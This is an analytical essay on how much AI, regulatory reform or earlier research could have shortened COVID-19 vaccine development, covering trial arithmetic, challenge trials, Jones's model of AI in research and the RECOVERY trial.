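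Amodei argues that much of the slowness of clinical trials comes from testing drugs that barely work. The average cancer drug extends survival by a few months and has serious side effects, so researchers need huge studies to measure the benefit, and regulators face difficult trade-offs. When a drug works very well, the trial can be smaller and approval is easier. He is right that a trial needs fewer cases when a vaccine is very effective, though Teslo's distinction between success rate and speed still applies.

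He writes that approval of the COVID-19 mRNA vaccines took nine months and "arguably should have" taken about two. Nine months matches the 277 days from Moderna's first injection to authorization. If the two months start on the same date, he is suggesting that approval should have come in mid-May 2020. The essay gives no schedule showing how a trial could have finished by then.

If he is right about the two months, his claim also supports the people who blame institutions. The vaccine would have been the same in May as in December, so the seven months would have been saved by running the trial differently and accepting different evidence, not by a better design. More intelligence could have saved that time only by changing what investigators, regulators and politicians decided.

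### Why the argument needs general AI

A narrow tool for designing vaccines could have improved the choice of sequence, which took Moderna two days, but it could have done none of what Shulman describes. It couldn't have helped a Chinese official learn that reporting an outbreak was safe, helped a president foresee how a testing failure would affect his re-election, or identified the committee that was holding up a challenge trial. An adviser on challenge trials would have needed to understand virology, the law and the ambitions of the people involved, and to use all three to make a plan. Separate narrow tools could help with some steps, such as spotting unusual clusters of illness, but someone would still have to decide how to act on the results.

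Amodei makes a similar distinction for science. He has in mind a "virtual biologist" that invents methods, designs experiments and directs robots or human assistants to carry them out. He says people most often misunderstand him to mean AI that analyzes data. The system he imagines is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and can work alone for weeks. Millions of copies could run at once, each at 10 to 100 times human speed.

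He thinks such systems would at first run into the same obstacles as people and later find ways around many of them. They might develop laboratory methods that replace animal experiments, improve the clinical trial system, or help create jurisdictions with less bureaucracy around trials. This argument is the strongest answer to the institutional view, because it treats laws and agencies as things that intelligence can change. But such changes are slow, and the people running the response in 2020 had months. Good models for reform can also exist for a long time without being copied. Australia lets most early trials begin once an ethics committee approves them and the sponsor notifies the regulator, without a second scientific review. Industry leaders told Teslo informally that sites there can start giving drugs to patients about twice as fast as in the United States.

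The FDA has begun to use AI in its own work. The Decoder's *FDA bets on AI and cloud monitoring for clinical trials* describes a pilot program, announced in 2026, in which the agency receives data from trials while they are still running. The FDA's chief AI officer estimated that this could shorten a trial by 20% to 40%, which would be 55 to 111 of Moderna's 277 days. The real saving would probably have been much smaller, because Moderna and the NIH had already overlapped the phases and authorization came 32 days after the first efficacy result. FDA employees have also complained that the agency's AI assistant regularly invents studies that don't exist, and a regulator could hardly cite such a system to defend a controversial decision.

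Amodei is much less confident about politics than about biology. He expects AI to help both sides in human conflicts and sees no strong reason to think it will favor democracy or peace, which partly supports Wiblin's objection about power. Even for health, he guesses that perhaps half of the benefits from AI would reach the poorest countries within five to ten years, which would be far too slow for a pandemic like COVID-19. However, he expects most people who reject new treatments to accept them eventually. In August 2026, Transformer, a publication about AI, quoted him as saying that the most accurate criticism of AI companies, including his own, is that they "haven't yet delivered on our big promises to benefit the world".

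## The case that experiments, factories and earlier research set the limit

Both arguments so far assume that changing the rules or thinking better could have sped up the slow parts of the response. A third camp, which is more doubtful, argues that Moderna could settle on a design in two days only because scientists had spent many years on the problems behind it. In this camp's view, the later steps took months because they needed mice, volunteers and factories, and a better idea doesn't make an immune system respond sooner. Amodei, who expects a great deal from AI, also puts the speed of the outside world first among the limits on intelligence. The third camp expects less than the other two from a change that begins in January 2020, and more from work that begins years before an outbreak.

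### What scientists knew before the outbreak

mRNA is a chain of four chemical building blocks, or nucleosides. Immune cells tend to treat RNA from outside the body as a sign of infection. Sensors on these cells, the Toll-like receptors, detect it and set off inflammation, which is a serious problem for a medicine made of RNA. Karikó, Buckstein and colleagues (2005), in *Suppression of RNA Recognition by Toll-like Receptors*, found a way around it. Natural RNA often carries small chemical modifications, and the team, which included the immunologist Drew Weissman, tested what they do. Ordinary RNA activated three of the human sensors. RNA with certain modified nucleosides, such as pseudouridine in place of uridine, did not. One or two modifications per molecule could be enough to suppress the reaction, according to Penn Medicine (2005), the health system of the university where Katalin Karikó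 and Weissman worked. Moderna and the Pfizer-BioNTech partnership later licensed the technology of Karikó and colleagues, and Karikó and Weissman shared a Nobel Prize for it in 2023.

The fatty particles must get the mRNA into cells before enzymes destroy it. *mRNA technology as one of the promising platforms for the SARS-CoV-2 vaccine* lists their usual ingredients: a positively charged lipid, cholesterol, a second fatty molecule and polyethylene glycol. Moderna mixed its lipids with the mRNA in a mildly acidic solution and then neutralized the mixture, a process researchers had described before the pandemic. The recipe doesn't depend much on which protein the mRNA encodes, so work on one vaccine carries over to the next.

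The third discovery concerns coronaviruses in particular. The spike protein changes shape as it fuses the virus with a cell, and after that antibodies can no longer block the infection. A vaccine should therefore show the immune system the earlier shape, but that shape is unstable. Pallesen, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Immunogenicity and structures of a rationally designed prefusion MERS-CoV spike antigen*, solved this for the virus that causes MERS by replacing two of the spike's amino acids with proline, which is unusually rigid. The prolines keep one joint in the protein from refolding, as *Antibodies and vaccines against Middle East respiratory syndrome coronavirus* explains. The altered spike provoked broader and stronger neutralizing antibodies than the natural one, and cells produced far more of it.

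The same change worked in the spikes of the SARS virus and of a coronavirus that causes colds, so when the new genome appeared, the NIH and Moderna already knew what to build. Corbett, Edwards and colleagues (2020) report in *SARS-CoV-2 mRNA Vaccine Design Enabled by Prototype Pathogen Preparedness* that researchers used a computer to put the two prolines into the new spike within 24 hours, without any new experiment to check that the change would work.

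The two organizations had also worked together to put the stabilized MERS spike into mRNA, and had shown that it protected mice from a lethal dose of the virus. Moderna had made more than 100 batches for human trials at its plant in Norwood, Massachusetts, and had positive phase 1 results for six other vaccines. The company could start making a batch for volunteers within five days of the genome's release.

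Some of this earlier work probably mattered more than the rest. Most approved COVID-19 vaccines use the two prolines, according to *Proscan*, a paper on software for placing prolines in proteins. But Jason McLellan, one of the scientists behind the change, thinks vaccines without it would still have worked, though perhaps somewhat less well. He is quoted in *It took a weekend to design a COVID-19 vaccine*, an article from Vanderbilt University Medical Center, which also notes that the AstraZeneca and Sputnik V vaccines don't use the prolines. China and India also approved vaccines made from whole inactivated virus, a much older method.

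Several quite different vaccine designs worked, which is good evidence that design was not the limiting factor. It also shows that COVID-19 was a fairly easy target. There is still no effective vaccine for HIV, which has circulated for over 40 years and killed more than 30 million people. Ivelin Georgiev, a vaccine researcher formerly at the NIH, told Vanderbilt University Medical Center that developing a vaccine would probably take much longer for a virus unlike any scientists had studied.

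### Why a sequence is not a vaccine

Moderna chose the sequence for its vaccine on 13 January, two days after the genome's release, and shipped the first doses for the trial on 24 February, 42 days later. Even a government willing to skip every test could hardly have started injecting people before then, and the batch was meant for a trial of 45 volunteers. Commentators sometimes write that Moderna "had the vaccine" on 13 January and that everything afterwards was a choice, but critics answer that all it had that day was a sequence on a computer.

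Nobody knew the right dose of Moderna's vaccine before the trials. The phase 1 trial compared 25, 100 and 250 micrograms, and Moderna chose 100 for phase 3. If a government had already ordered mass production at 250 micrograms, the same amount of mRNA would have made only 40% as many injections as at 100. At 25 micrograms it might have vaccinated four times as many people, perhaps with weaker protection. No regulator had ever approved an mRNA product, as Moderna warned investors in March 2020.

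There was also reason to worry that a COVID-19 vaccine could make the disease worse. Inactivated-virus vaccines against measles and RSV, a common respiratory virus, had worsened some children's illness when they later caught the infection. Some experimental SARS vaccines had done something similar in animals. To check for this, Corbett and colleagues gave mice doses too small to protect them fully, infected them, and examined their lungs. They found no sign of worse disease. In the main experiment, the mice received two injections three weeks apart and were exposed to the virus five weeks after the second, so it took eight weeks no matter how quickly anyone could analyze the results.

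The two-day claim is partly true. The sequence Moderna chose on 13 January 2020 is the one regulators authorized that December, so a factory that had started on it at once would have made the right product. But nobody knew that in January. Anyone proposing to build factories then would also have had to consider candidates that later failed, whose sequences looked promising too.

Supply was another obstacle. In March 2020 Moderna was still preparing the capacity to make "millions of doses", far short of the billion it planned for 2021.

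### How much faster the whole could go

Computer engineers have a formula for the benefit of speeding up part of a process. Amdahl's law, after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, concerns a process in which a fraction p of the time goes on a step that someone makes s times faster:

Overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p/s)

Eliminating a step that takes a fraction p of the total time makes the whole process 1 ÷ (1 − p) times as fast. The 65 days before the first injection were 19% of the 342 days from genome to authorization. Without them, the process would have taken 277 days, making it 1.23 times as fast. Removing only the two days of design would have made it 1.006 times as fast. The same calculation for each stage of Moderna's timeline gives the most that anyone could have gained by speeding up that stage alone.

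| Time removed | Days removed | Days left | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design of the vaccine | 2 | 340 | 1.006 |
| Everything before the first injection | 65 | 277 | 1.23 |
| First injection to start of phase 3 | 133 | 209 | 1.64 |
| Start of phase 3 to first efficacy result | 112 | 230 | 1.49 |
| First efficacy result to authorization | 32 | 310 | 1.10 |

Design, manufacture of the first batch and preparation for phase 1 together took 65 days, so no improvement in them could have saved the 171 days needed to halve the total time.

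The calculation assumes that the other steps would have taken just as long, which is doubtful because the length of phase 3 depended on how quickly volunteers caught the virus. If the first injection had come 65 days sooner, phase 3 would have begun in late May. The investigators would have been counting cases through the summer, without the steep rise in American infections that helped the real trial reach its result in November. They might have had to wait longer for enough cases, losing some of the 65 days.

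### Jones's model of AI in research

Amdahl's law treats one process with a fixed list of steps. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), Benjamin Jones, an economist at Northwestern University, examines how much faster a whole field would advance if machines became far better at some of its tasks. He opens with Amodei's remark about the marginal returns to intelligence and then tries to estimate those returns.

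In his model a research project consists of many tasks. If r is the output at each task, the rate of progress is proportional to a kind of average:

(average of r^θ)^(1/θ)

The parameter θ (theta) sets the strength of the bottlenecks. At θ = 1 the formula gives the ordinary average, so an enormous gain at one task produces an enormous gain in the result. Jones assumes that θ is negative, which makes the tasks complements, meaning that each is worth more when the others go well. Failure at any one task then reduces the result to zero. At θ = −1 the formula gives the harmonic mean, in which small values count most. If two equally important tasks each have an output of 1, and one output becomes infinite, the harmonic mean rises only from 1 to 2. Amdahl's law uses the same kind of mean.

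Jones then supposes that a laboratory divides a fixed budget optimally between people and machines. If m is the share spent on machines, then at θ = −1 unlimited machine productivity multiplies the rate of progress by 1 ÷ (1 − m)². With one-third of spending on machines, the factor is 1 ÷ (2/3)², or 2.25. But "machines" covers everything except labor, including microscopes, buildings and materials, and a cleverer AI doesn't make most of these more productive. If AI performs half of the machine tasks, the relevant share is one-sixth and the rate of progress rises by a factor of only 1.44.

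The formula squares the speed-up because the laboratory can also reallocate its budget. When a third of the work becomes free, that alone makes the laboratory 1.5 times faster, as in Amdahl's law. The laboratory can then move the money it spent on that third to the remaining tasks. Their budget grows from two-thirds of the total to all of it, which adds another factor of 1.5.

Jones's figures describe how fast a field progresses on a given budget right after the machines improve, not how long a single project takes. Dividing 342 days by 2.25 therefore doesn't show that AI would have delivered the vaccine in 152 days. Extra money can pay for more people to run a trial, but it can't shorten the 28 days between a volunteer's two injections. Amdahl's law is a better guide for steps like that, and it implies a smaller speedup.

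The results depend a good deal on θ. The limit of 2.25 rises to about 3.4 with weaker bottlenecks (θ = −1/2) and falls to 1.5 with extremely strong ones. Jones takes −1 as typical because that was roughly the median in an earlier study he co-wrote, which estimated θ in hundreds of scientific and technical fields. All the estimates were negative. But the study measured what happens when people on a team differ in ability, and bottlenecks between people and machines might be weaker or stronger. As more informal evidence, Jones notes that computers have improved some research tasks, such as the calculations behind economic statistics, by many orders of magnitude without a comparable improvement in our understanding of the economy. He also cites AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the structure of proteins, which transformed one part of drug design but did not by itself speed up the whole process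 very much.

Another result in the paper supports people who expect a lot from general AI. The low limits apply when machines get better only at the tasks they already do. If AI also takes over a quarter of the tasks that people now do, the upper limit at θ = −1 rises from 2.25 to 4. If it takes over 90% of them, the limit is 225. The number of tasks AI can perform therefore matters most, and superhuman skill at a few of them adds little. This fits Shulman's and Amodei's point that their arguments need general AI, not a tool for designing vaccines. Jones, however, expects progress to accelerate only modestly in fields such as drug development, where experiments make up much of the work. By his calculation, even a datacenter full of geniuses would fall short of a tenfold acceleration if more than about half of the human tasks had to be done outside a computer.

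### Ways around a slow step

People who put more weight on intelligence can accept this arithmetic and still object that the list of steps isn't fixed, because knowledge can remove a step entirely. The vaccine itself is an example. To make a protein vaccine, a manufacturer usually has to develop a line of cells that produces the protein. Corbett and colleagues estimate that this, together with making protein fit for human use, takes more than a year. With mRNA, the equivalent work took Moderna 25 days. If it had taken 365 days and every other step had stayed the same, authorization would have come after 682 days, in late November 2021. Earlier research therefore saved Moderna about as many days as the whole process took in 2020. The world would not have waited until late 2021 for a vaccine of some kind, though, since makers of inactivated and viral-vector vaccines were also quick.

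It is harder to see how anyone could have removed the wait for infections in phase 3. An immune measurement that reliably predicted protection might have replaced it, but establishing one for COVID-19 required data from vaccinated people, which nobody had in early 2020 and which more thinking alone would not have produced.

Planners can also change the order of steps. Moderna began making the batch for volunteers while the animal studies were still being set up. By the time the first volunteer received an injection, scientists had confirmed that cells made the right protein and that mice produced antibodies to it. Had Moderna first waited for an eight-week infection experiment in mice, the trial would have started around 11 May instead of 16 March. Overlapping steps requires both a plan and someone willing to pay for work that may turn out to be useless. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness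 Innovations (CEPI), an international organization that funds vaccines against epidemic diseases, paid for Moderna's first batch. The time saved therefore owed at least as much to an institution as to clever scheduling.

The most promising reply is to run slow experiments years before an outbreak, when there is time for them. The NIH had chosen MERS as a "prototype pathogen", a virus that researchers study closely so that they can respond quickly to its relatives. Corbett and colleagues propose also studying the 24 other virus families they count as known to infect people. Even the preparation for coronaviruses was incomplete. In early 2020, Moderna's published lists of vaccine candidates and positive phase 1 results included influenza, Zika and several other viruses, but not MERS. A small human trial of the MERS vaccine in 2018 or 2019 could have shown which doses of a stabilized coronavirus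 spike people tolerate and how strongly they respond. Moderna and the NIH might then have shortened the 133 days between the first injection of the COVID-19 vaccine and phase 3, though the FDA would probably still have wanted some data on the new vaccine.

Even the modest speedups in Jones's model look more useful over a decade. If research had gone 1.44 times as fast for the ten years before 2020, scientists would have begun the pandemic with more than four extra years of progress. This assumes that the speedup lasts, and Jones warns that it may shrink as the remaining problems get harder. It also assumes that the extra progress would have been in a relevant field.

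### What the earlier research says about intelligence and institutions

The modified nucleosides and the stabilized spike were products of intelligence. A few people saw what others had missed, and their work later made a very large difference. This is close to Amodei's view that a small number of discoveries drives much of the progress in biology. More capable researchers, human or artificial, might have made these two discoveries sooner.

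The discoveries behind the mRNA vaccines required laboratory work. Karikó and Weissman had to expose immune cells to different kinds of RNA to learn which ones set off the sensors. Pallesen and colleagues used electron microscopes to obtain detailed structures of the spike protein, worked from those structures to alter it, and then tested whether the altered protein produced antibodies. An AI system that designs good experiments could have reduced the number of failed attempts, but someone would still have had to run the successful ones.

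Some people who could have helped also did not see the value of this research. In 2016 McLellan and his colleague Andrew Ward applied for a grant, and one reviewer wrote that the significance of a vaccine against coronaviruses in general "may not be high", even though SARS and MERS had both caused deadly outbreaks by then. Amodei's own example of neglected work was mRNA vaccines. This evidence suggests neglect but does not prove it. McLellan and his collaborators still did the research, and a lack of money does not fully explain the 15 years between the nucleoside paper and the first mRNA product, because RNA's instability was also a technical obstacle.

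The reviewer's remark was a misjudgment, and it mattered because the funding system gave weight to that judgment. A better forecaster on the panel might have prevented it, or a rule that set aside money for every family of viruses known to infect people, whatever the reviewers thought of the odds.

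## Could the trials and the approval have been shorter?

The three camps disagree most clearly about the 277 days between Moderna's first injection and its authorization. Amodei thinks this period should have been about two months. On his blog, Więcek divides the work on the Pfizer, Moderna and AstraZeneca vaccines roughly into two months of design, two more to start phase 2, another two to start phase 3, four to get results and three to four weeks for approval. He concludes that the eight months between design and approval matter most for speed.

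Critics have proposed at least six ways to save time, most of them during the pandemic's first year. The savings can't be added up, because several of the proposals would have saved time only in combination with another change.

### Why phase 3 takes months

Investigators in a phase 3 trial can't control how many volunteers meet the virus, so they have to wait for cases. The number they can expect is

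cases = participants × infection rate × time

Each COVID-19 trial needed about 100 to 200 infections to establish high efficacy with confidence, according to Więcek in Asterisk. A dozen infections can be enough to distinguish an excellent vaccine from a useless one, but they leave the size of the effect very uncertain and provide almost no information about how well the vaccine works in older people or against severe illness.

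Pfizer and BioNTech enrolled 43,548 people and assigned half of them to the vaccine and half to a placebo. Volunteers had two injections 21 days apart, and the investigators counted COVID-19 cases that began at least seven days after the second. There were 8 cases in the vaccine group over 2,214 person-years (one person-year is one person followed for a year) and 162 in the placebo group over 2,222. The rate of illness was therefore 95.0% lower in the vaccine group, which is the vaccine's efficacy. The placebo group's rate was about 1.4 cases per 1,000 people per week. At that rate, the investigators had to follow tens of thousands of people for an average of 46 days each to record 170 cases.

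If the virus had been a tenth as common, the same trial would have needed 460 days per person instead of 46. Slow Boring's *The case for vaccine challenge trials* centrally complains that the usual phase 3 trial depends on a society failing to contain the disease. *Progress and Pitfalls in the Quest for Effective SARS-CoV-2 (COVID-19) Vaccines*, a review from October 2020, raised the same concern and noted that companies were extending their trials to harder-hit countries.

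Trials can also run short of volunteers. In 2025 the FDA began asking for large placebo-controlled trials before it would support COVID-19 vaccines for people aged 50 to 64. Cyprus Mail's *Pfizer, BioNTech halt US COVID vaccine study after recruitment struggles* (2026) reports that the two companies started one in healthy adults and closed enrollment on 6 March 2026 with too few participants to produce the data. An executive involved in the trial said over 80% of willing patients failed the health screening, according to BioSpace's *Pfizer, BioNTech Halt Large US COVID-19 Vaccine Trial Over Slow Enrollment*. In 2020 there were plenty of both volunteers and infections.

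### Larger trials and earlier trials

Więcek writes in Asterisk that doubling the number of participants would halve the expected length of a trial. That is right for the wait for infections once everyone has had both injections, but the 28 days before Pfizer could count a volunteer's illness would not have changed. Recruitment also takes months. If enrollment and the infection rate are steady, total cases grow with the square of time, because each week adds new participants and another week of exposure for the earlier ones. Doubling the pace of enrollment then shortens the wait by a factor of √2 rather than 2.

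Pfizer's trial began on 27 July, so infections among its first volunteers could be counted from 24 August. The first result came 77 days later, on 9 November. Dividing 77 by √2 gives 54, so twice as many sites might have brought it about 23 days sooner.

The obstacles were money and logistics. One recent phase 3 trial, for a tuberculosis vaccine, was expected to cost $550 million. But Więcek cites an estimate that Operation Warp Speed would have paid for itself by shortening the pandemic by 12 hours, so saving three weeks would have been worth far more than it cost. The harder problem was finding enough trained staff and suitable sites at short notice, in places where the virus would be spreading two months later.

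Starting phase 3 earlier would have saved more time. Moderna began phase 2 at the end of May and phase 3 on 27 July. Starting both at once would have saved it about 60 days. Phase 3 would also have produced safety data sooner, and could have met the FDA's request for two months of follow-up around the end of August at the earliest. Companies already knew how to overlap phases and did so in 2020.

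However, Moderna would have had to choose a dose on very little evidence. In phase 1, the 250-microgram dose caused more adverse reactions than the 100-microgram one. Moderna would also have needed around 30,000 doses for the vaccine group by early summer. Więcek attributes some of the delay between phases to making doses for volunteers, and notes that manufacturers became much faster at this during 2020.

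### The early analysis, the safety follow-up and the review

Pfizer originally planned to look at its data after only 32 cases. The result would have counted as positive if at least 26 of the 32 people had received the placebo (Buntz, 2020). A split of 26 to 6 corresponds to an efficacy of 77%. With a vaccine that is 95% effective, only about one case in 21 occurs in the vaccine group. That would be one or two of the 32 cases, so the vaccine would almost certainly have passed.

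Albert Bourla, Pfizer's chief executive, repeatedly suggested that the company would have data in October. On 27 October Pfizer disclosed that it had not yet done the first analysis, which came in November and covered 94 cases. Więcek says in Asterisk that companies dropped or delayed some early analyses after discussions with regulators. If recruitment and infections had been steady, the 32nd case would have occurred around 8 October, but it probably occurred later because American infections rose steeply in the autumn.

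Waiting for more cases had some value, because a vaccine's protection might fade or be weaker in some groups. Viele, a statistician quoted by Castaneda in Clinical Trials Arena, said that efficacy might be only 60% among the 70 cases still to come. He thought an overall figure of 50% was unlikely, because the vaccine would have to stop working altogether. The later cases were therefore unlikely to change the decision, even if they changed the estimate a good deal.

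Even so, the early analysis would not have brought authorization forward, because the FDA required two months of safety follow-up. Pfizer applied on 20 November. If it applied as soon as it met this requirement, half of the vaccine recipients had received their second injection by about 20 September, and a one-month requirement would have allowed an application on 20 October. The table assumes that the 32nd case had occurred by 20 October.

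| Change to Pfizer's trial | Earliest application | Days saved |
|---|---|---|
| Early analysis at 32 cases, two months of follow-up | 20 November | 0 |
| Analysis at 94 cases, one month of follow-up | 9 November | 11 |
| Early analysis and one month of follow-up | 20 October | 31 |

Więcek also objects that the rule set a proportion of participants instead of a number. Half of Pfizer's vaccine group was nearly 11,000 people, while a trial half the size could have satisfied the FDA with 5,400. A company that kept enrolling people to collect cases faster might therefore have had to wait longer to satisfy the safety rule, even though it had more safety data. Requiring a fixed number of people would have avoided this without lowering the standard.

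The FDA's final review took 21 days from Pfizer's application. The British regulator authorized the vaccine nine days sooner because it had been reviewing data in stages as they arrived, whereas the FDA reanalyzed the company's raw data and held a public meeting of its advisers. Saving those nine days required no new technology. Together with the 31 days from the table, they would have moved the American decision from 11 December to 1 November, 295 days after the genome's release. CEPI estimated, according to Asterisk, that the existing system could have taken 250 to 300 days at best.

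### Challenge trials

Challenge trials would have removed the wait for chance infections, because researchers expose the volunteers on purpose. *A cost/benefit analysis of clinical trial designs for COVID-19 vaccine candidates* models one with 250 healthy people aged 18 to 25, 200 of them vaccinated and 50 not. If half of the 50 fell ill, the researchers would have 25 cases, about as many as Pfizer's placebo group of 17,500 produced in a week. Więcek thinks 100 to 200 participants would have been enough to prove efficacy within weeks. The trial itself would take about eight weeks, including the two injections, two weeks for the immune response and two weeks of exposure and observation.

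As early as 31 March 2020, *Human Challenge Studies to Accelerate Coronavirus Vaccine Licensure* argued that human challenge studies could be ready before most vaccines reached efficacy testing, and that ordinary trials could continue alongside them. About 40,000 people said they were willing to take part, and two of the major manufacturers explored the method. Many volunteers hoped or assumed that they would speed up a vaccine, according to Medical Xpress (2023).

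Preparation was the main scientific obstacle to human challenge trials. Researchers must grow the virus to the purity that medicines require, then find a dose that infects most people without making them very ill. *Human challenge trials to assess the efficacy of currently approved COVID-19 vaccines* describes the procedure that advisers to the World Health Organization proposed. One to three volunteers first receive a very small dose. If these volunteers stay safe, three to five more receive the same dose, followed by another five to ten, before the researchers raise it tenfold. The researchers have to watch each group before moving on to the next.

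Experts disagreed about how long set-up would take, so the cost-benefit analysis used times from 30 to 120 days. In August 2020 the journalist Jon Cohen said in *Reporting COVID-19* that two laboratories expected to have suitable virus by September, and that dose-finding would come after that. Phase 3 trials were under way by then.

The first challenge study of COVID-19 began in London in March 2021 and involved 36 volunteers aged 18 to 29. The researchers gave them a small dose of virus in the nose, and 18 of the 34 whose results they analyzed became infected. None became seriously ill. The study didn't test a vaccine, and by then Britain had already been vaccinating the public for three months. But the British government announced the study's funding only in October 2020, so its schedule is weak evidence of how fast a determined government could have moved.

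If preparations for a challenge trial had begun on 1 April 2020 and taken 120 days, the virus would have been ready at the end of July and a vaccine result would have followed in late September, six weeks before Pfizer's. If they had taken 30 days, the result could have come in late June. AI Impacts estimates a saving of two months, which falls between the savings in these two cases. Prindle Institute's *Medical Challenge Trials* reports a much wider range of one to eight months, which would have saved between 720,000 and 5.76 million years of life. The upper end is hard to believe, because eight months before the actual authorization was the middle of April, when Moderna's first volunteer was only just due for a second injection.

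A faster but riskier way to infect volunteers deliberately would have been to have them spend time with someone who was already ill. Researchers would not have needed to manufacture the virus or find the right dose, but they would have had little control over how much virus each person got. The danger to a small group of young people would still have been modest. If one infection in 10,000 is fatal at that age, infecting 50 unvaccinated volunteers carries about a 0.5% chance that one of them dies.

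The bioethicist Charles Weijer took the opposite view in a Cato Unbound debate (2021), arguing that the promised gains were illusory because nobody could design proper safety measures without good data on the disease. Researchers who deliberately infect people with malaria can cure them quickly, but no such treatment existed for COVID-19. His argument was strong in March 2020 but weakened as doctors learned how rarely young people became severely ill.

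A harder scientific problem was using results from 20-year-olds to predict how well a vaccine would protect 80-year-olds, who most needed protection and whose immune systems respond less well. Phase 3 later found similar efficacy in older volunteers, so extrapolating from the young would have been right, but only by luck. Researchers could have reduced the uncertainty by comparing antibody levels in the two age groups.

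According to Więcek, regulators showed no real willingness to approve a vaccine on challenge data. A challenge trial also could not have met their safety requirements, because vaccinating 200 people gives almost no information about side effects. Meeting those requirements would still have meant vaccinating and following thousands more people, and in 2020 that follow-up kept Pfizer from applying for authorization until 20 November. Challenge trials would therefore have saved time only if combined with an earlier large safety trial, which together might have allowed authorization in September.

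### Antibodies as a substitute for cases

Regulators don't require a new trial with tens of thousands of people for each updated influenza vaccine because they can rely on a correlate of protection, an immune measurement that predicts whether a vaccinated person is protected. Testing for it takes only a small number of volunteers. If scientists had known a correlate for COVID-19, phase 1 might have been almost enough to judge efficacy.

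To find an antibody level that predicts protection, researchers compare the levels of vaccinated people who fall ill with those of people who don't. Moderna's phase 3 trial eventually supplied the data. An analysis published in late 2021 estimated efficacy at 78% for people with a low level of neutralizing antibodies, 91% at ten times that level and 96% at a hundred times. In 2022 the FDA authorized boosters aimed at new variants without waiting for case counts. The first vaccine trials had to be slow partly because they had to collect the data that allowed later trials to be shorter.

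### Early access for the elderly

In the summer of 2020, some people proposed vaccinating care home residents before phase 3 trials ended. The United States has a procedure, often called compassionate use, that lets patients receive an unapproved drug on a doctor's recommendation. Deborah Birx, the White House coronavirus coordinator, encouraged manufacturers to use it, but none did. Więcek thinks regulators or companies saw it as too risky.

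Shorter trials and a faster approval could have gotten vaccines to the people in greatest danger about three months earlier. The economists Markus Bjoerkheim and Alex Tabarrok estimated that this would have saved the lives of 40,000 American nursing home residents. Supply was probably not a serious obstacle. The United States had around 1.3 million nursing home residents, who would have needed 2.6 million doses, and Pfizer and Moderna made about 70 million by the end of 2020.

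The objections were mostly about evidence. In September nobody knew whether the vaccines protected frail people, and many residents would have died within weeks of an injection for unrelated reasons. Without a comparison group, doctors could not have told these deaths from deaths caused by the vaccine, and newspapers would have reported them either way. But the first doses would have been scarce, so officials could have used a lottery to decide which homes went first, with the homes still waiting as the comparison group. This would have protected some residents and produced data on frail people, whom challenge trials leave out.

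### Russia and China

Two governments went ahead before phase 3 results. Russia, one of the two, approved Sputnik V on 11 August 2020 based on studies in 76 volunteers, all of whom received the vaccine. Interim phase 3 results the following February put its efficacy at 91.6%. But doses were scarce, and by mid-2021 only about one in eight Russians had completed a course. Distrust of the vaccine was also widespread, though it's difficult to know how much of it came from the hurried approval and how much from a longer history of distrusting the authorities.

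China approved a vaccine from CanSino for its armed forces in June 2020. In July it began giving vaccines from Sinopharm and Sinovac to selected workers, and nearly a million people had received Sinopharm's by November. China had almost eliminated the virus at home, so these injections prevented few infections, and the manufacturers had to run their phase 3 trials in countries such as Brazil and the United Arab Emirates. Later trials put efficacy against illness at 78% for one Sinopharm vaccine, about 58% for CanSino's and 51% for Sinovac's among Brazilian health workers. A government that authorizes vaccines before phase 3 can't yet tell which ones work better.

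### The RECOVERY trial

Britain's RECOVERY trial was the pandemic's best example of a fast trial, though it tested treatments, not vaccines. Its investigators, based at Oxford, enrolled their first patient on 19 March 2020, nine days after drafting the protocol. Doctors in ordinary hospitals entered a few details about each patient on a website, which randomly assigned the patient to usual care alone or usual care plus one of several drugs. The investigators compared every drug with the same usual-care group and learned of most deaths from national records. By mid-June they had enrolled over 11,500 patients at more than 175 hospitals.

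On 16 June 2020, 89 days after the RECOVERY trial enrolled its first patient, its investigators announced that dexamethasone, a cheap, decades-old steroid, reduced deaths among patients hospitalized with COVID-19. They had compared 2,104 patients given the drug with 4,321 who received usual care.

| Patients at enrollment | Died within 28 days, dexamethasone | Died within 28 days, usual care |
|---|---|---|
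| On a ventilator | 29.3% | 41.4% |
| On oxygen only | 23.3% | 26.2% |
| Neither | 17.8% | 14.0% |
| All | 22.9% | 25.7% |

(The apparent harm to patients who needed no oxygen could have been due to chance.)

A vaccine trial could not have been as quick as RECOVERY with so few people. About a quarter of RECOVERY's usual-care patients died within a month, which gave the investigators plenty of outcomes to compare, whereas fewer than one in 100 of Pfizer's placebo recipients fell ill with COVID-19. Preparation time is a fairer comparison. RECOVERY went from a draft to its first patient in nine days because one health service ran the hospitals and the investigators asked doctors for very little paperwork. Elsewhere, researchers ran many trials that were too small to show whether a treatment worked. Kevin Bugin and Janet Woodcock of the FDA found that only about 5% of the groups in COVID-19 treatment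 trials worldwide were in randomized trials of adequate size.

The RECOVERY trial is evidence that expert judgment could not have replaced data. Doctors had argued about steroids for viral pneumonia for years, and WHO guidance in early 2020 advised against using them routinely for COVID-19. A good forecaster might have rated dexamethasone more likely to work, but its benefit for some patients and possible harm to others only became clear once thousands had been randomly assigned. Designing such a simple trial took intelligence, and a capable adviser could have urged other countries to copy it, but those countries would still have needed hospitals that would follow a common protocol.

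### What haste could have cost

Aaronson complains that investigators repeatedly halted phase 3 trials for days or weeks because one volunteer, often one who had received the placebo, had developed strange symptoms. He wants such halts weighed against deaths from the disease. To do that, regulators need to know which harms a longer trial would have found.

If nobody in a group of n people suffers a given harm, statisticians can be 95% confident that its true rate is below about 3/n. For the 21,720 people who received Pfizer's vaccine, that is about one in 7,200. Even a very large trial is likely to miss rarer harms. In April 2021, European regulators linked Johnson & Johnson's vaccine to unusual blood clots, based on eight American cases, one of them fatal. All eight occurred within three weeks of vaccination, as BioWorld (2021) reports, so a second month of follow-up would have added little.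 Two months later, the FDA added a warning about myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, to the fact sheets for the mRNA vaccines (BioWorld (2021)). In both cases, the evidence came mostly from monitoring after the rollout.

Skipping phase 3 would have been far more dangerous than shortening its follow-up, because most of the reassurance about safety came from the number of people in the trial and much less came from the second month. If 300 people took a vaccine and none were seriously harmed, a serious harm could still affect one person in 100. A harm that affects one in 2,000 would probably go unnoticed in a group that small, but would injure 50,000 people if 100 million were vaccinated. Pfizer's phase 3 vaccine group would have included about 11 such cases.

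Organizations also make mistakes when they hurry. AstraZeneca accidentally gave many of its volunteers a lower first dose than planned, which made its results harder to interpret.

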